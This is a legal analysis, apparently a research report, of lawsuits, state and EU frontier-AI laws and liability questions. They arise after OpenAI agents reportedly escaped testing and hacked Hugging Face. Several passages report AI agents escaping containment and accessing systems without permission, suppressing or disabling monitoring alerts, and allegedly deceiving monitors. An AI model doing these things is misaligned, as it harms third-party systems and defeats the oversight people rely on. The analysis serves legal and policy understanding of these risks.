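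The attack on Hugging Face is over, whereas the lead paint was still on people's walls, so OpenAI can argue that a risk of further attacks does not yet interfere with anyone's rights. Bonta would presumably answer that OpenAI's agents kept escaping. In September, one reached a public chatbot through a gap in its training environment.

The unfair competition claim covers both what the agents did to other people's systems and what OpenAI told the public. Bonta alleges that the company promised strict controls and constant oversight but ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The deception allegation looks easier to prove than the nuisance claim because the state can compare OpenAI's statements with its internal records and does not have to show that anyone lost money by believing them.

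Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), while OpenAI called it "unprecedented". Both could be right, because courts usually ask whether a company could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not its exact form. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the New York Times in an article carried by The Indian Express that foreseeability could still be hard to prove if a model behaved harmfully for the first time.

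The alleged earlier escapes are therefore the most important part of Bonta's evidence. He also points out that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, but a general warning is much weaker evidence than a specific failure. In another alleged incident, in June, OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites. This would have been a warning only if OpenAI had noticed it before the July attack, and the company did not disclose it until September.

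Bonta also cites OpenAI's October report that agents the company was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The report came too late to prove that OpenAI should have foreseen the July attack, but it supports an order covering future tests.

Bonta described the attack as "only one of 80 known incidents". The figure comes from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but not all of them are confirmed cyberattacks. The count also depends on how an incident is defined, since OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly reviewing tens of thousands of cases of some kind.

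Bonta wants civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court counted misleading statements as separate violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants. The penalties were that large because the trial judge had counted a great many separate communications.

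Hugging Face would get none of the penalties. The state is also asking for restitution, but under this law that means returning what a company took from someone, and the money Hugging Face spent on repairs did not go to OpenAI. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, but it would be difficult to determine what profit a failed test produced.

The order Bonta is seeking may matter more than the money. It would make OpenAI monitor its models and test them in secure environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

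OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit singled out the company over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He said OpenAI had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The complaint about being singled out has some merit as a matter of fairness, but it is a weak legal defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying working radios, even though few other tugs had them. That was a negligence case, but a judge deciding whether OpenAI's testing was unreasonable might well apply the same reasoning. No ruling in California's case has come to light.

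### The nonprofit's lawsuit

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in the same court on 29 September. It alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law, which forbids accessing a computer, or causing one to be accessed, "knowingly and without permission". Only the computer's owner or lessee can sue under that law, so LASST is suing under the Unfair Competition Law, which treats a violation of another law as an unlawful business practice.

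A private party can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if it has lost money or property. LASST says it had to divert resources from its normal work to educate regulators and the public about the attack, according to ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where the association had diverted staff to deal with an insurer's policy, the California Supreme Court accepted that an organization's staff time can count as such a loss, provided the organization did not spend that time on the lawsuit. OpenAI can object that explaining the dangers of technology is LASST's normal work.

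The word "knowingly" is a bigger problem for LASST, because OpenAI learned of the attack about a week later. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports LASST's answer that OpenAI already knew its agents were out of control. Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* reports that LASST also accuses OpenAI of switching off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests and then failing to supervise the agents closely. A developer has good reason to switch off such filters to find out what a model can do. The alleged lack of supervision is more serious, but even very poor supervision would not by itself mean that OpenAI knew about the break-in.

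LASST also invokes section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since January 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that the section bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". A defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame other people, and the section does not remove the need to prove knowledge. It also refers to harm to the plaintiff, but the agents broke into Hugging Face, not LASST.

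LASST wants a court order barring OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission and requiring safer development practices. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit". There is no known ruling in this case either.

### Florida's request to stop new models

On 1 June, before the attack, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued five OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman. He accused them mainly of hiding ChatGPT's dangers from the public, including children. He had reviewed the ChatGPT conversations of the man accused of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists claims under Florida's consumer law and for negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Uthmeier is seeking damages and penalties of up to $10,000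 per violation.

On 28 September, Florida's attorney general asked for a *temporary injunction*, an order that would apply while the case continues. It would stop OpenAI from developing any model without safeguards and approval from an independent third party, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). It would also bar OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida.

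Uthmeier cited the attack on Hugging Face and the Australian incident, but relied heavily on statements by OpenAI's leaders. Board member Paul Christiano had said he saw "a meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Altman had told the UN Security Council that OpenAI "should not train models" without an extremely strong case that people could keep them under control. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* quotes both.

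These statements are good evidence that OpenAI's leaders take the danger seriously, but they don't show that the company broke Florida law. Courts normally grant a temporary injunction only to a party that is likely to win and would otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair. OpenAI can also argue that an order to stop developing models goes well beyond a lawsuit about ChatGPT's users. Such an order might have little effect outside Florida, because the provision Uthmeier cited allows an injunction "effective throughout the state".

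OpenAI had paused the training of its most capable models three days before Uthmeier's request. It said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Florida wants an outsider to decide when training can resume.

OpenAI tried to move the case to federal court, but Judge Aileen Cannon sent it back to the state court in Highlands County. That court's next step is to decide on the injunction, according to FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*. No decision has come to light.

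### The federal inquiry

The FTC's investigation became public on 30 September. It concerns possible liability for harm to consumers and covers OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers.

The commission has not published a legal theory. The most likely basis is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. In *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide* (2015), a federal appeals court allowed the commission to use this rule against a hotel company whose allegedly careless security had let hackers steal customers' payment details. The rule is harder to apply to the July attack because the direct victim was a company, so the commission would have to identify an injury to consumers.

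Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has rejected the idea that agents "break loose" on their own. He suggested that liability would fall on the developers or users who instruct them, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. OpenAI was both developer and user in July. Ferguson was less definite about tools that behave unexpectedly, and asked whether an innocent user should be liable for a result nobody foresaw.

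The FTC is unlikely to recover much money for victims. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the commission's power to seek an injunction in court does not include making a company repay consumers. The commission's orders must also be specific about what a company has to do. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), an appeals court threw out an order requiring a medical laboratory to maintain reasonable data security as too vague to enforce. The FTC has announced no charges over the attack.

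### If a thief had run the model

Suppose that a criminal had stolen the weights of OpenAI's unreleased model and used them to attack Hugging Face.

| Legal theory | Who relies on it now | After a theft |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI broke the hacking law through its agents | LASST | Mostly fails, because the thief made the break-in |
| OpenAI misled the public about safety | California and Florida | Survives if the developer made false claims about its security |
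| OpenAI created a public nuisance | California and Florida | Survives in a weaker form, based on careless security |
| OpenAI was negligent | Florida | Survives, but the developer can blame the thief |
| OpenAI made a defective product | Florida | Weakens, because the developer did not supply the thief |
| OpenAI used an unfair practice under federal law | Possibly the FTC | Survives, since *Wyndham* also involved criminals |

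LASST's theory depends on OpenAI having run the agents itself. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the group's argument that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents." In law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, and an AI agent is not a person. The American Law Institute's 2006 summary of agency law treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it. That helps LASST because OpenAI was using the program, but after a theft the same rule would suggest that the thief is responsible. Section 1714.46 would add little in that case, since the developer would blame the thief instead of the AI.

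Claims about careless security hold up better because they concern what the developer did before the attack. Letting an agent escape a test environment is a similar failure to letting an intruder into the system that stores a model's weights. The New York Times reported that OpenAI employees had raised concerns about security during model tests and that the company had ignored those concerns. Warnings about protecting weights would be just as useful to someone suing after a theft.

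After a theft, the developer could also argue that the thief's crime was a superseding cause. OpenAI does not have that defence for the July attack by its own agents. It is making a related argument in lawsuits by survivors and victims' families over the Florida State University shooting. In October it told a federal court that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and OpenAI again asked for dismissal in November (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

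If OpenAI won that case, the ruling would only partly help the developer of a stolen hacking model, because such a model can carry out a break-in as well as provide information. But that developer never meant the thief to have its model, whereas OpenAI offered ChatGPT to the public, including the accused gunman.

A state suing for public nuisance might not need to link a particular attack to the stolen copy. Finding a useful remedy would be harder. A court can order a company to fix its test environment, but it can't recover copied weights. It could require better protection for the next model or, as in the lead paint case, make the company help pay to reduce the danger.

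The deception claim would depend heavily on what the developer had said. Anthropic's admission in August that its defences could not stop sophisticated state hackers would make it hard to accuse the company of promising too much. But it would also help a hospital suing for negligence, because it shows that Anthropic foresaw the danger.

In early August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve everything relating to the attack, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). The models ran on OpenAI's systems, so the company should have most of what investigators need. If a thief ran a stolen copy of a model, the record of what it did would be on the thief's machines. The developer would have evidence of how the theft happened, which might prove that the developer was careless but not that the stolen model caused a particular break-in.

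### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic publicly filed to sell shares on the stock market on 26 October. Risks take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The company told investors that people could sue it over harm caused by its models. It also warned that state-backed hackers or insiders, including people who took jobs there under false identities, could get into its systems.

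Anthropic said it might not be able to insure itself adequately. It wrote that a catastrophe might cause losses too large for any single insurer, and potentially for the whole insurance industry, to cover. It also told investors that it was legally unsettled whether an AI agent's actions count as a product, a service or something else.

The company added that the limits on liability in its contracts might not be "enforceable or adequate" for claims over autonomous agents. Those limits would help even less after a theft, because a contract generally binds only its parties, and a hospital attacked with a stolen model would probably not have agreed to any limit for that kind of harm.

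Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies planning to sell shares commonly list a very wide range of risks. The filing is therefore not evidence that Anthropic expects to lose such a case, though a plaintiff could cite it as further proof that the company had foreseen a theft.

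## Duties to secure models and report thefts: California, New York, Illinois and the EU

California is suing OpenAI under nuisance and consumer laws that predate AI models. California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws aimed at the developers of the most powerful models, and the European Union regulates the same developers under its AI Act. All four laws require developers to address the security of their models' weights. If a thief stole a restricted model's weights but had not hurt anyone with them, the three state laws would not require the developer to report the theft, but the EU's rules probably would.

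### Who the laws cover

California's SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has applied since January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, a heavily revised version that takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315, as WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) reported in July.

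The American laws apply to *frontier models*, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Developers rarely publish how many calculations they used, but models such as Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra are presumably above the threshold. Everyone who trains such a model must report certain incidents, but only *large* developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million, have security duties.

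The EU presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" at a tenth of that computing power. Its AI Act sets out the duties in general terms, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives developers a detailed way to meet them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused. The people who led the drafting of the code's security chapter assumed it would cover only 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

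| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; security plans and audits from January 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Duty to secure weights | Large developers must publish a security plan and follow it | The same | The same, plus a yearly outside audit | "Adequate" protection for the model and its physical infrastructure |
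| Is a theft of weights reportable? | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | The same | The same | Yes, under the code |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
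| May victims sue under it? | No, apart from whistleblowers | No | No | No |

Illinois's duty to report incidents probably begins in January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists it among the duties that begin in 2028, but the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets that date for the security plan and the audits, not for the section on reporting.

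New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, while California's SB 53 has no such limit, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The limit makes little difference for a product sold nationwide, but New York's law might not apply to the theft of an unreleased model kept entirely in California.

### What developers must do to protect the weights

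California, New York and Illinois require each large developer to publish a *frontier AI framework*, a document describing how it handles ten subjects. One subject is the protection of "unreleased model weights" from tampering or transfer by people inside or outside the company. None of the three states sets a minimum security standard, such as a level on RAND's scale.

The states can fine a developer for failing to follow its own framework, but a theft is not a violation in itself. If a developer had promised to keep its weights on isolated machines and a thief found them on a laptop, the attorney general would have a strong case, but there might be no case if the developer had promised very little. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise the developer to promise less. Anthropic admitted in August that its defences could not stop the most sophisticated attackers. This is compatible with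 all three laws, provided its framework did not claim otherwise.

EU law requires "adequate" protection, so a developer can't comply just by lowering its own promises. The European Commission's *Recital 115*, an explanatory passage in the Act, lists accidental leaks, unauthorised access and model theft among the dangers to consider. Under the code, a developer has to set a "security goal" naming the attackers its defences are meant to stop. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that the necessary measures include protection against insiders. The Commission can find the goal too low, but "adequate" is vague, so a developer would have plenty of room to argue.

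The code also exempts a model from these security measures once it is less capable than one that anyone can download, because stealing it would then add little to what a thief could already do.

The states' word "unreleased" is ambiguous, but the more sensible reading is that it refers to weights the developer has not published. The duty would then cover GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI sells widely without releasing its weights, as well as models still in testing. The word could also refer to the weights of models not yet on the market, which would let a developer drop the subject from its framework on the day it began selling a model. If the legislatures had meant that, they would probably have used "deploy", the laws' word for making a model available to customers.

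The state laws may not cover a model stolen early in its training. A company counts as a frontier developer once it starts training a model intending to use more than 10^26 calculations, but the model counts as a frontier model only after its training has passed that number.

The laws cover contractors' systems only indirectly. A developer must report an incident involving one of "its" models wherever the weights were, so it would have to report a theft from a cloud company's data centre. The cloud company would have to report only incidents involving frontier models it had trained itself. In Illinois, the auditor must assess the developer's internal controls, including how its contractors carry them out. This is the closest any of the state laws comes to addressing the weakness that let the Discord group use Mythos.

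Developers also have no duty to publish a safety report before giving a model to an outside company mainly for evaluation, because the states do not count this as deployment. The vendor in the Discord case had access for that kind of work. The security plan still covers the weights, but the public may hear nothing about a model that dozens of contractors can already use.

### What counts as an incident

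The three states define a *critical safety incident* in almost identical words. It is any of the following:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, "that results in death or bodily injury"
- harm from a catastrophe of a kind defined in the law
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe

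The condition about death or injury applies to every kind of interference with weights, not only to theft. This is hard to dispute because SB 53's whistleblower chapter has its own definition, in which damage to property is enough. California's legislature therefore knew how to include financial harm and left it out of the reporting duty. The wider definition helps decide which employees have special protection, but it does not expand what the company must report.

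Access to a hosted model does not count as a reportable incident, however harmful the result, unless it leads to one of the other three kinds of incident. All three laws define weights as the model's numerical parameters, and someone who types in questions receives only the model's answers. It would be a strained reading to treat running a model as accessing its weights, though a lawyer could argue for it. Under that reading, anyone who used a hosted model with a stolen password would be treated as having stolen its weights.

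The phrase "results in" will be the next difficulty. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court read similar words in a drug law to require proof that the death would not have happened without the drug. State courts need not follow that decision when they read their own laws, but a developer would cite it. If a gang that broke into a hospital's systems with a stolen model could have done so just as easily with a free one, the developer could argue that the theft did not result in a patient's injury, so no report was required. The EU's definition, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), covers an incident that "directly or indirectly" leads to the harm, which leaves much less room for this argument.

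The second kind of incident does cover some purely financial losses. A catastrophe must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The developer's "storage" of the model can count as contributing to the catastrophe, so the definition covers careless storage followed by theft. But if the harm comes from a cyberattack, the model must have carried it out with "no meaningful human oversight". An attack on the scale of NotPetya would count if a stolen model ran it alone, but perhaps not if a criminal directed each step.

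Each state also has a faster deadline. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This rule applies only to a "critical safety incident", and a theft becomes one only after somebody has been hurt. If a developer learned that thieves were about to use its model against a hospital, staying silent would be reckless but probably would not breach the 24-hour rule.

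New York's legislature originally passed a much broader bill. According to National Law Review, its reportable incidents included theft of weights, unauthorized access to them and unauthorized use of a model, provided there was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The revised version, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced that list with California's. It was reasonable to object to the old wording, because "unauthorized use" might have covered many of the thousands of accounts that resellers and hijackers misuse. Leaving out thefts of weights is much harder to justify, because they should be rare, only a few companies could suffer one, and the state already keeps incident reports out of public records.

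The office that will run New York's law may be able to fill part of the gap, because it can make rules requiring additional reports that would improve safety. A developer might challenge a rule covering thefts without injury by arguing that the legislature had deliberately removed such thefts from the law.

### Three cases

The table assumes that all four laws are fully in force and that the developer has signed the EU code. The last row also assumes that the hospital is in Europe.

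| | The Discord group's use of Mythos | Weights stolen, no known harm | Weights stolen, then a hospital outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | No report | No report | If a patient is injured or dies: Office of Emergency Services, 15 days |
| New York | No report | No report | If a patient is injured or dies: an office in the Department of Financial Services, 72 hours |
| Illinois | No report | No report | If a patient is injured or dies: the emergency management agency and the attorney general, 72 hours |
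| European Union | Arguable: AI Office, 5 days | AI Office, 5 days | AI Office, 5 days for the theft, with a separate deadline for the outage |

Only the Californian and European laws were in force in April 2026, when Bloomberg reported the Discord group's use of Mythos Preview. Nobody has claimed that the group accessed the model's weights or injured anyone, so Anthropic owed California no report. Whether it owed the EU one depends on whether it had supplied the model to anyone there, and on whether strangers using a restricted model for two weeks is a "serious cybersecurity breach", which the EU code requires companies to report within five days. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents. If Anthropic did owe the EU a report, and learned of the group's access from Bloomberg's story on 21 April, the report was due by 26 April.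 No such report is publicly known.

A cautious company would probably have sent a report, because the code's signatories accept that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, act legal doubts whether that principle will hold in practice. The code also calls for developers to track relevant information before anything goes wrong, since records are easily lost or overwritten. This tracking would be useful in a case like this one, where most of the evidence is in the logs.

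The code gives the copying of weights by an intruder as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach, so a signatory would have five days to report it. The AI Act itself only requires developers of these models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", although BCLP, another law firm, attributes the five-day deadline to the Act. The Act defines serious incidents as those that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A company that had not signed the code, such as Meta, could argue that a theft with no known harm was not a serious incident. The Commission might reply that stolen weights are valuable property, though the developer would still have its own copy. Freshfields notes that the Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents covers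 a different group of AI systems, so it doesn't settle the point.

In the United States, a developer whose security failure allowed the theft could have broken the law and still have no duty to report it. For example, its published framework might have promised that only 50 employees could reach the weights when 500 could, and a thief might have got them through one of the 500. Any of the three attorneys general could seek a fine for the broken promise, if they found out. In Illinois, the yearly audit might reveal it, because the auditor must describe material departures from the law's requirements and the developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days.

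Elsewhere, an employee would be the most likely source of information about a violation. California's SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who report violations if their jobs include managing the risk of critical incidents. It also requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous reporting channel, update them monthly and pass their complaints to directors every quarter. The law did not require such a channel when OpenAI staff complained about security before 2026. New York's act does not protect whistleblowers.

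Suppose a developer discovers on 1 March that someone has copied its model's weights. On 20 March an attack shuts down a hospital's computers for three days. On 10 April investigators tell the developer that the attackers used its model and that a patient died because of the outage.

Under the European code, the developer would have to report the theft by 6 March, two weeks before the attack. The AI Office could then warn likely targets. The developer would have to report to New York and Illinois by 13 April and to California by 25 April. If other patients were still in imminent danger, it would also have to tell an authority by 11 April.

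If nobody had died or been injured, the states would receive no report, even if the shutdown had cost the hospital millions of dollars. This could realistically happen, since researchers found no increase in deaths after WannaCry. A stroke made worse by late treatment should count as a bodily injury, but a postponed check-up does not. The developer might also never learn that its model was involved, and then none of the deadlines would start.

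Under the European code, the developer would also have to report the outage itself within two days if it was a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. A hospital outage that ends within three days might not qualify, although lost patient records could make the disruption irreversible. The developer has 10 days to report a death and 15 to report serious harm to someone's health, counted from when it learns that its model was involved.

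The hospital would learn little from the state, because all three states exempt these reports from public-records requests and will publish only anonymous summaries, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. The exemptions apply to requests from the public, so a hospital that sued the developer could still ask the court to make the developer hand over its copy of the report.

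### Fines and lawsuits so far

No developer is publicly known to have been fined or given an order under any of these four laws for failing to protect a model. New York and Illinois can't bring a case before January 2027, and the European Commission has been able to fine these developers only since August 2026. The order that made Anthropic switch off its models in June was issued under federal export rules.

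California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is most likely to bring the first case. In late September he subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) said his office was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with state law. But the claims listed at the top of his November lawsuit, the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, do not include violations of SB 53.

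SB 53's reporting requirement does not fit the July attack well. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but this did not make the attack reportable because nobody was hurt. The provision on deception is more likely to apply, because Bonta alleges that OpenAI's models try to deceive the systems monitoring them, according to the Associated Press. But he would have to show that the models had done this outside a test designed to provoke deception, and that it had materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

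SB 53 also bans materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, with a fine of up to $1 million for each. The maximum fine is 400 times the $2,500 penalty being sought for each violation under the unfair competition law. But SB 53's ban excludes statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and the older law covers misleading statements about any subject.

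For a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the largest European fine would be $600 million, and the largest single fine in New York or Illinois would be $3 million. Even several state fines would cost such a company less than a serious investigation. The state fines apply only to large developers, so a start-up with $400 million in revenue would have to report a theft that caused a death, but the penalty sections would not apply if it failed to do so.

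None of the fines would go to victims. Someone hurt by a stolen model in California might still be able to use SB 53 indirectly, through an unfair competition claim. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the state's Supreme Court let consumers base such a claim on a federal banking law that gave them no right to sue. A hospital could try to bring one against a developer that had ignored its own framework. It would have to show that the violation had cost it money, and it could win a court order but not damages. For damages it would need another claim, such as negligence, which all three state laws leave available. New York's act also specifies that nothing in it stops a large developer from blaming someone else for the harm, such as the thief.

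### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. Trump described it as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

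Each company that signed the White House's four-point AI accord agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and make sure they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Each also agreed to have an internal team check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator assess them and an independent board committee oversee the work. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the terms at length. The four commitments deal with how a company's own models behave, and none mentions stolen weights, insiders or reporting an incident to the government.

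The accord's most useful addition is probably the outside audit, which could start well before the Illinois audits in 2028. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord specifies no common auditor or testing method. An audit could also satisfy the accord without checking who can copy the weights. A company that falsely claimed in public to be following the accord might face a deception claim, much as OpenAI does over its earlier promises.

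The accord leaves open the possibility that its commitments will become law. According to Crowell & Moring, a new federal group, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its announcement on 4 October, or by around the start of February 2027.

For now the accord can't replace the state laws, because it has no reporting requirement. California, New York and Illinois let a developer report under a federal standard instead, but only if that standard is at least roughly as strict about reporting incidents. Illinois also requires the standard to include comparable audits.

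## Who would pay after an attack with a stolen model: a worked case

Fines under the laws on AI models go to governments, so a hospital shut down by hackers using a stolen model would have to seek compensation under older negligence law. No court is known to have applied that law to a stolen model, but courts have decided cases about stolen chemicals, explosives and anthrax. An invented case can show how those decisions would apply.

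Suppose a developer restricts access to a model because of its hacking ability. It gives a testing contractor a full copy of the weights to find out how easily someone could train away the model's refusals. The developer's published rules require two people to approve every copy of the weights, but the developer switches this check off at the contractor to save time, despite a written warning from its own security team.

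On 1 March an employee of the contractor copies the weights and sells them to a gang for $2 million. The developer notices the theft on 10 March and tells the FBI the next day. On 1 May the gang uses the model to find an unknown flaw in a remote-login program and shuts down a group of American hospitals for three weeks. The hospital group loses $500 million: $350 million in income and $150 million spent on rebuilding its computers. Delayed treatment also injures a few patients.

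### Everyone except the developer

The gang is liable for the whole loss, but it works from a country that does not extradite hackers. The employee is probably liable for the whole loss too, because the law treats a person who knowingly gives substantial help to an attack as a principal wrongdoer (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2009, *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort*). He might deny knowing what the buyers planned, though that would not be very convincing given that they are a gang. But he has $2 million at most, and the government may take that first, as it did with Peter Williams's earnings from the Trenchant exploits.

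An employer is not usually liable when an employee steals from it, so the hospital group would argue that the contractor itself was careless. A school board in Buffalo once tried to defend itself by arguing that it was not liable for its employees' theft. In 1972 two 15-year-olds with summer jobs at a school took magnesium powder and potassium nitrate from an unlocked laboratory and dropped them out of a window, meaning to collect them after work. An eight-year-old found the chemicals, played with them and some matches, and burned his hands, arms and face.

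The board argued that the students had acted outside their jobs. Chief Judge Cooke (1983) wrote for New York's highest court in *Kush v. City of Buffalo* that this was irrelevant, because the board's duty came from keeping dangerous chemicals rather than from being an employer. A contractor that keeps a dangerous model is in much the same position. It might not be able to pay, however, since a small testing company may have only a few million dollars of insurance.

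The maker of the remote-login program is less likely to have to pay. Selling software with a flaw is not careless in itself, and ordinary testing would not have found this one. The hospital group also accepted the program's licence, and such licences usually limit the maker's liability to roughly what the customer paid. The maker would be more likely to have to pay if it had known about the flaw for months and done nothing.

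The defendants would also blame the hospital group. Suppose it had left an obsolete server connected to its main network, which helped the gang spread. In most states this would reduce its compensation. According to Goldberg and Zipursky, roughly two-thirds of states also bar a claim completely if the victim's share of the fault is large enough, typically around half.

The hospital group could also face claims. Bloomberg Law's *Ascension Health Patients Advance Suit Over 2024 Data Breach* (2026) describes a ruling that let patients sue a hacked hospital system for carelessly failing to protect their personal information.

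### Whether the developer owed a duty of care

The developer is the only defendant likely to have $500 million. It would first argue that it owed the hospital group no duty, because people generally don't have to prevent strangers from committing crimes. In *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999), a federal appeals court rejected a claim against fertilizer makers over the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, in which terrorists used fertilizer. Courts have also rejected shooting victims' claims that gun makers sold guns carelessly.

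But fertilizer and gun makers sell to the public, and this developer was supposed to restrict access to its model. A lawsuit over the anthrax letters of 2001 is a closer comparison. Robert Stevens, who worked for a publisher in Florida, died after inhaling anthrax from one of the letters. His widow alleged that the anthrax came from either an army laboratory or a private one, and that samples had been missing from the army laboratory since 1992.

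Florida's Supreme Court held that a laboratory handling material such as anthrax owes the public reasonable care to stop anyone from taking and spreading it. Justice Anstead (2008), in *United States v. Stevens*, stressed that potential victims could do almost nothing to protect themselves once the anthrax was loose. A hospital attacked through an unknown flaw is not quite as helpless, but it has no patch to install. The court decided only duty and left causation for trial, but the government settled before trial in 2011 for $2.5 million without admitting fault.

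Courts in other states often consult the *Restatements*, summaries of American law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Under section 302B of the second Restatement (1965), a person can be careless by creating an unreasonable risk that someone else will commit a crime. The third Restatement starts from a general duty of care for anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm, and it counts making another person's crime more likely as creating such a risk. The jury then divides the blame by percentages.

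Goldberg and Zipursky object that this is a recommendation, not a description of what courts do. They argue that under the third Restatement's reasoning, a man who co-signs a car loan for a friend prone to road rage could be liable when the friend hits someone. They also note that about two states reject the typical claim against an owner who left the key in a car for every one that allows it.

That is an obstacle for the hospital group, because a stolen car is an obvious comparison for a stolen model. The group's best reply comes from the cases on lending cars and guns, in which courts have held people responsible for dangerous property they still controlled. The developer still had the right to control the contractor's copy when the employee took it. A duty of care seems likely in Florida and is a close question in many other states.

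### Whether the developer was careless

Courts compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Under the formula Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), leaving out a precaution is careless if the precaution would have cost less than the loss it could be expected to prevent.

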